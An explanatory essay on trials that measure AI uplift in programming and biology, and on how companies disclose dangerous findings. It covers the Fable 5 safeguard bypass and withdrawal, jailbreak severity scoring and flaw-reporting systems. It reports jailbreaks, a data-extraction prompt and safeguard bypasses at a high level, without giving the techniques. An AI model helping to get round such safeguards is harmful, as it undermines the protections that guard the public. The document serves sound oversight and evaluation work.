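From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each of them listed real tasks and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because METR randomised tasks instead of people, it could compare each programmer's work with AI to the same programmer's work without it. Over 246 tasks, it estimated

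S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' own forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
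| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small, but a saving of 20% is far outside the interval. One weakness is that the programmers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI. But they believed that AI was helping, so any wishful reporting should have made the slowdown look smaller.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the setting contributed to the slowdown, because the programmers knew their projects very well and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.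 METR (2025) also worried that readers would conclude from the result that AI tools are not generally useful.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The participant had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Holding back tasks became a much bigger problem when METR tried to repeat the trial.

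### The second trial

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable.

Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic AI users never joined the study. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

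Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, saving 20% of the total time. If the programmer keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only about 7%.

METR concludes that AI probably speeds programmers up more than its figures suggest, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and people. It uses assumptions that favour a high number and does not present 20% as a best guess.

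METR is now considering other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which stops people from withholding tasks but makes the work less realistic. Or it could assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but this design would be less sensitive to small effects, and even more people would probably refuse to take part.

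### How far to trust users' impressions

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with it. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. In retrospect, respondents estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. The two results are compatible because the survey covered different people and only about 2% of those METR emailed responded. But METR has reasons to doubt the answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

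In the first trial, programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, but they misjudged the difference AI made. A programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. A user who thinks a model has got worse since March has a similar problem, because they don't see the March version working on today's task.

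Users' reports of events, such as an agent deleting a file, therefore deserve more trust than their estimates of how much a model helps or how far it has declined. The same caution applies to praise, such as when a company quotes customers who feel twice as productive. METR did not test how well people notice changes between versions of a model, so its 39-point gap between belief and measurement can't be used to correct complaints about a decline.

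### Planning trials in biology

Testing whether chatbots could help beginners make biological weapons also calls for trials with people, but a direct test would be unethical. Researchers instead ask participants to write plans, which experts grade, or to do safer laboratory work that needs similar skills.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, was one of two early studies that appeared in January 2024. RAND had 15 groups of three people plan attacks. All had internet access, and some also had a chatbot. According to the summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, experts' ratings of the plans made with and without a chatbot were "statistically indistinguishable", and the experts judged none of the plans viable. Walsh (2024) objected that RAND may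 have overstated its conclusion that chatbots don't increase the risk of an attack, because it had tested only planning. In the main design, only four groups used each of the two chatbots, far too few to detect a moderate effect.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Graders did not know who had used GPT-4. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. The larger difference among experts doesn't show that they benefit more, because only they got a version of GPT-4 that never refused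 to answer.

By 2025, Anthropic was reporting much larger effects. It gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The groups had 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, without uncertainty intervals. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people could change those ratios a lot.

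Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. The company also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people doing basic tasks, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so it had little room to help. Another pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The results tended to favour the group with AI, but ten people were too few to establish a difference.

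### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that model the work of producing a virus. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safeguard classifiers. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers registered the main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the work began. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

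| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all tasks together | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row compares four people who succeeded in one group with five in the other. The interval is so wide that the models might have reduced success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the tasks proved much harder. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% would require about 350 people in each group, according to the formula used earlier for benchmarks.

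The other rows suggest a modest benefit. The two results for cell culture come from one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement, and cell culture was one of several tasks. The estimate for a typical task uses more of the data, but the researchers chose that analysis after they saw how few people had finished. People with models also got further, on average, in the tasks they didn't complete. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect on the main outcome. That conclusion is reasonable for these novices and models, provided "large" means well over double.

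The AI industry had an interest in the result. Two funders had seats on the trial's advisory board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major AI developers. Anthropic co-sponsored the study. The board authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design, and blind assessment and preregistration also left them little room to influence the result.

Experts' predictions were as far off here as in METR's first trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict what share of participants would finish the core tasks. The median prediction was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Between the second and eighth weeks, trial participants with models came to think the models helped less, while those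 without became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Months and money

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its researchers in an account published by METR (2026). They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. The work itself then took eight weeks. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session and the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

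Time is a bigger obstacle than money. By the researcher's account, LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for models, cost $2.9 million. METR's first trial of programmers was far cheaper, with pay of about $74,000 for roughly 490 hours of work. But by the time METR published it in July 2025, Anthropic had already replaced the Claude models that most participants had used.

Companies can get answers sooner by grading plans and recruiting fewer people. Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, with PhD-level biologists. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but no plan was fully viable. Experts may therefore benefit from newer models, but the trial did not test whether they would also do better in a laboratory.

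In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a small planning trial of its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is the right way to find out what releasing Beam would add, but such comparisons can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each of five successive models makes people 1.2 times as successful as the one before, no single trial may detect the change, even though people end up about 2.5 times as successful. Adding a group with only internet access would reveal the total increase.

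### Tests that take days

A company that can't wait for a trial can give the model questions written by experts and compare its answers with theirs. Anthropic used 33 questions about biological weapons when it released Opus 4. The model beat the experts on 17, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27, but the company considered the human grading unreliable. Anthropic's previous model had already scored above the expert average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

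Question sets are most useful when a model does badly. If it can't answer basic questions even with good elicitation, it probably can't guide a beginner through the work. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can guide one. Drawing on Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Hong and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure hands-on skill. Experts also write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

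Participants in the laboratory trial could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a separate study of novices working only on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), models from the same period raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. Mid-2025 models clearly helped novices answer questions, but they did not produce a comparable gain in the laboratory.

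Newer tests come closer to real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI has also asked its models to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments and had outsiders test GPT-6.2 Astra on simulated laboratory work, as Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. None of these tests includes a novice using the model.

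Trials with people can also underestimate the danger. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had access to AI models never uploaded an image, though doing so could have helped them find mistakes. All participants had only four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker might practise for months. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

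Records from an old trial can make quick tests more relevant. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, the organisation that designed the Virology Capabilities Test. It covers one task that begins with a planning step on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with access to models seemed to have passed that step, and 12 of them then completed the task. Laboratory notebooks showed that 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate was therefore 41% among people with a workable plan, compared with 21% among those who had seemed to pass the planning step. Those 29 may also have been the more able participants.

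Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Without recruiting new participants, a company could give each new model the questions on which earlier novices got stuck. If the model still gave bad advice, that would be a reason to expect little uplift on those steps. If it gave good advice, only another trial could show whether novices would follow it successfully.

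## Publishing results when the capability could do harm

A trial with human participants takes months, but in June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release because of a report the public has never seen. Anthropic responded with its own re-test and published only the conclusions.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it.

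On June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in The Batch, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

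The government and Anthropic agree that Amazon's bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, but they agree on little else. The government's account comes from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, and from unnamed officials in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's account comes from its own posts, including *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and from an unnamed source close to the company.

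| | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | The full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | Routine defensive work that weaker models also do |
| What officials asked for | That Anthropic repair or withdraw Fable 5, which its chief executive refused to do | That Anthropic withdraw it within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| How Anthropic reacted | It brushed off the warning, and its chief executive could not be reached | Its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused a repair |

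A test could settle only the dispute about what the bypass unlocked. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had checked that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. By June 30, it said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 matters most because it comes from a Chinese company, and RANE's *U.S. Anthropic export controls chill U.S. AI industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China getting access to Mythos 5. On Anthropic's evidence, Chinese users could already get everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model.

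Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the models' answers. AISLE's re-test of the Mythos Preview findings in April had shown that a model's task is much easier if the tester points it to the right code. This matters less for the exploit demonstration, where every model starts from a known flaw. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities were already known, so they may have been in the training data of any of the models, including Fable 5.

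A larger gap is that the re-test covered only what was in Amazon's report. If officials had seen the bypass unlock far more than that, the comparison left out the capabilities that mattered most. They have not published any evidence that they did.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, posted on June 9 that the team had extracted malicious answers to single questions "within a few hours of access". After two more days of work, the bypass sometimes also worked over several steps of a hacking task. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak was consistent with this but sounded more reassuring. The institute does not sell models, so it had less reason than Anthropic or Amazon to slant the result.

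US government testers at CAISI examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic does not report that CAISI repeated the comparison with weaker models, which was the company's main argument against the order, so the comparison rests on Anthropic's word.

Amazon told Fox Business that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. The government's letter contained no specifics, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Withholding the exact technique was reasonable, but Anthropic could have published the number of tasks it tried and each model's success rate without helping any attacker.

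Anthropic published the comparison on the first day, but the order stood for another 18 days. The government lifted it on June 30, after weeks of negotiation in which Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick saw "significant progress". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and if the bypass gave attackers nothing new, it protects hardly anyone in return.

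If the order was a false alarm, it was an expensive one. The British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that a government that intervenes should at least follow a predictable process. (The Batch discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.)

### A scale for bypasses

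Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these the safety margin. If a bypass unlocks only these requests, the answers a user gets do little damage. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within the safety margin.

According to Anthropic, every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. If that is true, testers will find one whether a model's safeguards are strong or weak, so finding one is almost no evidence of how strong they are. Officials can learn more from how long skilled testers took to find the bypass and how much they could do afterwards.

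Companies and governments had no agreed way of judging this. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a bypass on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn it into an attack.
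- Discoverability: how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

Anthropic's outline does not include a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule could change the ranking. If each criterion runs from 0 to 10, a well-known trick that gives attackers nothing new might score 0, 2, 8 and 8, while a secret, difficult method that greatly helps experts might score 9, 5, 2 and 1. Adding the scores ranks the trick higher, 18 to 17, but multiplying them ranks the method higher, 90 to 0. Multiplying makes more sense for capability gain, because a trick that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however many people know it.

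Capability gain is the uplift of the earlier trials applied to a failed safeguard:

capability gain = what an attacker can do with the bypass − what the same attacker can do with the best available alternative

If the difference is zero, withdrawing the model doesn't protect anyone from that bypass, because attackers can use the alternative. But the alternative must be available to them, so a rival's model that would refuse the same request is a poor comparison. Anthropic says the other models in its test needed no bypass. The tasks must also be hard enough to separate the models. A task on which Fable 5 ties with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 can't have drawn on the superior hacking skill that Anthropic claims for Mythos 5.

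The comparison has the same weakness as the trial of Reflection's Beam, because each new model raises the standard for the next one. The companies drafting the scale all develop or host models, so they share an interest in low scores. Governments would have more reason to trust a score from CAISI or the British institute.

### Who gains from publication

A published result can warn defenders, correct a false alarm and let other people check a claim. It can also direct attackers to a weakness, advertise what a model can do and help rival developers catch up. The extra harm from attackers is roughly

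harm added = attackers who would not have found it themselves × damage each can do per day × days until defenders repair it

When any of these factors is close to zero, a company can publish nearly everything. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, but nobody had put it into use, so there were no systems to attack. The post also describes a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but the full version that protects real data was unaffected.

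Outsiders could easily check the HAWK result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check because it speeds up an attack that is still impractical. A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

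Describing a flaw in a working system in the same detail would give attackers instructions for exploiting it. Companies have tried several ways of publishing less, which differ in who can verify the claim and what an attacker learns.

### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, OpenAI looked for misuse and let selected partners study the larger versions.

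One partner group, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. Releasing the largest version therefore added little to what anyone could already download. Anthropic later made the same argument about Fable 5, but for GPT-2 an outside group had collected the data.

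Until November 2019, only OpenAI and its partners could test claims about the full model. Others could test the smaller versions and guess about the full one. Would-be imitators learned that a larger model trained in much the same way would write better. In August, six months into the delay, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

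OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November. That can't show whether the caution was necessary, because OpenAI would have reported the same thing whether the model was harmless or the delay had prevented misuse.

Companies now use staged releases mainly for hacking skills. OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI runs Astra on its own computers, so it can stop the release if it goes badly, whereas it could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

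When a company announces that its model has a dangerous capability, an attacker learns that the capability exists, but not how the model does it. Whether outsiders can check the claim depends on whom the company allows to test the model and what those testers may say publicly. Mozilla and curl both published what Mythos Preview had found in their code, and curl's verdict was unfavourable. A testing programme provides much better evidence if its members may publish unfavourable results like curl's. The company still gets publicity from announcing a dangerous model, even during the months when hardly anyone can contradict it.

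### Committing to a secret

In the Mythos Preview announcement, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding unrepaired vulnerabilities made some of their claims hard to verify. To let people hold the company to its word, they used cryptographic commitments. These work as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a document about an undisclosed flaw.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of seemingly random characters, called a hash. It publishes the hash.
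3. The people responsible for the software repair the flaw.
4. Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can run it through SHA-3 to check that the hash matches.

If Anthropic changed a single comma in the document, the hash would be completely different. One of the published hashes is 56 characters long, or 224 bits. To prepare two documents with the same 224-bit hash and choose between them later, a cheat would need to compute about 2¹¹² hashes, which no computer can do. An attacker also can't work backwards from the hash to the document. They could guess the contents of a very short document and check each guess by hashing it, but adding a long random number to the document removes that risk.

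Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to those responsible. For flaws reported by April 7, the day of the announcement, the deadline was August 20 at the latest.

Until Anthropic releases the document, outsiders can verify only that the company has committed to some text. After the release, anyone can verify that the company had the document in April and judge whether the flaw was real. The hash can't prove that the model found the flaw without a person's help, or show how many false reports the model produced along the way.

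Anthropic's broadest claim was that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and a few hashes in a blog post can't support that number. The company could have hashed every report and published a single hash of the full list of hashes. Once the vulnerabilities were fixed, an auditor could have picked reports at random. If 10% of the reports were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false report 96% of the time. The published hash would also have let the auditor detect whether the company had removed bad reports after April.

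The text published alongside a hash may help attackers, even though the hash itself reveals nothing. Next to one hash, Anthropic describes an unrepaired memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers who share a computer, and says the program uses a language designed to prevent such errors. These details narrow an attacker's search but don't help readers check the claim.

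### Telling governments first

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects government systems, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

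Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) confirming that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies say that they promptly told the US government, that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

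The secret had begun to leak before either announcement. By December 5, rumours had been getting more specific for a couple of weeks, according to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026). They spread much faster after the NSA's warning. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, told people to assume that the weaknesses affected RSA and elliptic curves, the two methods that protect most of the web. Cloudflare carries a large share of web traffic and had received a briefing. Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) attributes increasingly dire speculation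 to the lack of details, including claims that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

Some experts tried to work out the secret from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", because the agency told operators to look for all curves except two large ones but accepted RSA as a stopgap. The list is weaker evidence for this reasonable guess than it appears, since none of the methods on it had approval for national security systems anyway (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA would probably have listed the small curves whether or not anyone had found a weakness in them. Valsorda also noted that the NSA now accepts a mixed old-and-new method it used to discourage, which suggests that the agency is in a hurry but doesn't show which algorithm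 worries it.

Valsorda may still be right. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of those curves was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to be practical. Any advice specific enough for defenders to follow also shows attackers where to look, so companies and governments can't avoid this problem entirely.

By coincidence, Anthropic had published a different cryptographic result in full on November 30, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. It concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. That result also caused alarm, but within days outside cryptographers judged it interesting and no threat to anything in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). They couldn't assess the secret findings in the same way, and some people confused the two. The published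 result shows that experts can calm an alarm quickly when they have the details, though the comparison is imperfect because the secret findings worried the NSA more and may be worse.

A few institutions could check the secret claim. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials had confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat. The two companies also reached their results separately, which makes a shared mistake less likely. But it also makes the discovery harder to keep secret, because a third developer may well find the same thing. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and could lose their access if they speak. Independent experts therefore can't tell the public whether "no immediate threat" means years or months.

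Attackers learned that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them and, from the advice, roughly where to search, so searching is more worthwhile than it was in November. According to the joint statement, slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is plausible, though both companies have a business interest in continuing the research. Both are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

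Soghoian sees a problem with telling the NSA first. An agency that reads other people's messages may prefer that a weakness stay unfixed, and outsiders can't tell whether it already knew of this one. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and NIST, the standards institute, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. NIST's only statement by December 7 named no algorithms.

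A government that learns of a finding first can also control what happens next. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused this kind of research. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances and let it see any findings first. Under such rules, a company might no longer be free to publish even a result like the one on HAWK.

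### Outside review with redactions

A company can also show its evidence to an independent reviewer and remove sensitive details before the reviewer publishes a verdict. In November 2026 METR, with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

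Here the company was guarding against rivals more than attackers. Keeping details from rivals can serve safety, if faster progress everywhere leaves less time for precautions, but a company would also do it to protect its business. A reader who sees only the redacted version can't tell which motive was behind a particular cut.

Only METR could verify the estimate, so the estimate's value to everyone else depends on METR's independence. One good sign is that METR also criticised Anthropic, saying its August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's review gave investors and regulators an outside estimate of what had already happened, which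 the filing did not provide.

Redactions can change the conclusion a reader draws. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR told readers which way the hidden evidence pointed, which a reviewer can usually do without revealing the evidence. The review is much less useful if the company can also delete such statements.

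The same method would have suited the Fable 5 dispute. A reviewer with Amazon's report and Anthropic's test records could have said whether the weaker models had received hints, how often those models succeeded, and whether the bypass did more than Anthropic admitted, while telling attackers almost nothing.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in AI, security and law, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. It borrows from software security, where people who find a flaw normally tell the maker privately and publish after a deadline. They would use a standard report that identifies the system and version and explains how to reproduce the flaw. Companies would run reporting programmes open to a broad range of flaws, and would promise not to sue or ban people who follow the rules. A coordination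 centre would pass reports on to everyone they concern.

The centre matters because the same flaw often affects several models. If a finder tells only one company, its competitors remain exposed, and the finder may not know whom else to contact. The promise of legal protection matters because many companies' terms forbid attempts to get round safeguards, even by people who want to report flaws.

An earlier case shows how a disclosure deadline can work for a model. In 2023 a team that included Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, found that a simple prompt made ChatGPT print passages memorised from its training data. The team told OpenAI in August and published the method in November, after the 90-day wait that is usual in software security. Publication let anyone check the result and also taught attackers the technique, but OpenAI had already had three months to block it.

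If such a system had existed in June 2026, Amazon could have sent a standard report to Anthropic and the coordination centre. The centre, which would have had no stake in the answer, could have asked OpenAI and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, whether their models did the same. Amazon might still have called the Treasury, but officials and Anthropic would both have had a written report to act on. Since then, Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The programme is narrower than what Longpre and colleagues want, because it covers one type of flaw and only Anthropic judges the reports.

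A fixed 90-day deadline would not suit every case, because the time needed for a repair varies so much:

| What needs repair | Who can repair it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of a model that the company hosts | The company | 19 days from the order until Fable 5 was available again |
| A flaw in a program | Its developers, then its users | Anthropic allows up to 135 days before it publishes |
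| A widely used cryptographic method | Nearly every organisation | US agencies have until 2030–31 for their most important systems and 2035 for the rest |
| Safeguards of a model that people have downloaded | Nobody, for existing copies | No limit |

A finder could reasonably publish results about a hosted model within weeks. In cryptography, waiting until everyone has fixed a weakness would mean staying silent for years about something others may find sooner. A deadline for repairs doesn't help with downloaded weights or with some capabilities. If a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, the company could improve the safeguards around its own copy, but the instructions would still work. The finder could safely publish the score and the fact that the model had passed, but never the model's answers.

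## Whether companies should run rapid public tests, and how

Companies now decide case by case whether to answer a disputed claim with a test. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models on the day of the government's order, but took seven weeks to explain Claude Code's decline. A company could instead say in advance which claims it will test, how soon and by what method, and commit to publishing every result.

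### The case for a commitment

A company can settle some disputes without running a test. If users suspect that it has replaced a model, it can check its records, while outsiders may need weeks of monitoring to find out. It can also run last month's build next to today's and change one layer at a time. But OpenAI's engineers had full access during the Codex inquiry and still missed a setting that made some customers' programs eleven times slower. A company can also give someone else the same access. The company's access therefore means that it has to take part in the test, but not that it should judge the result.

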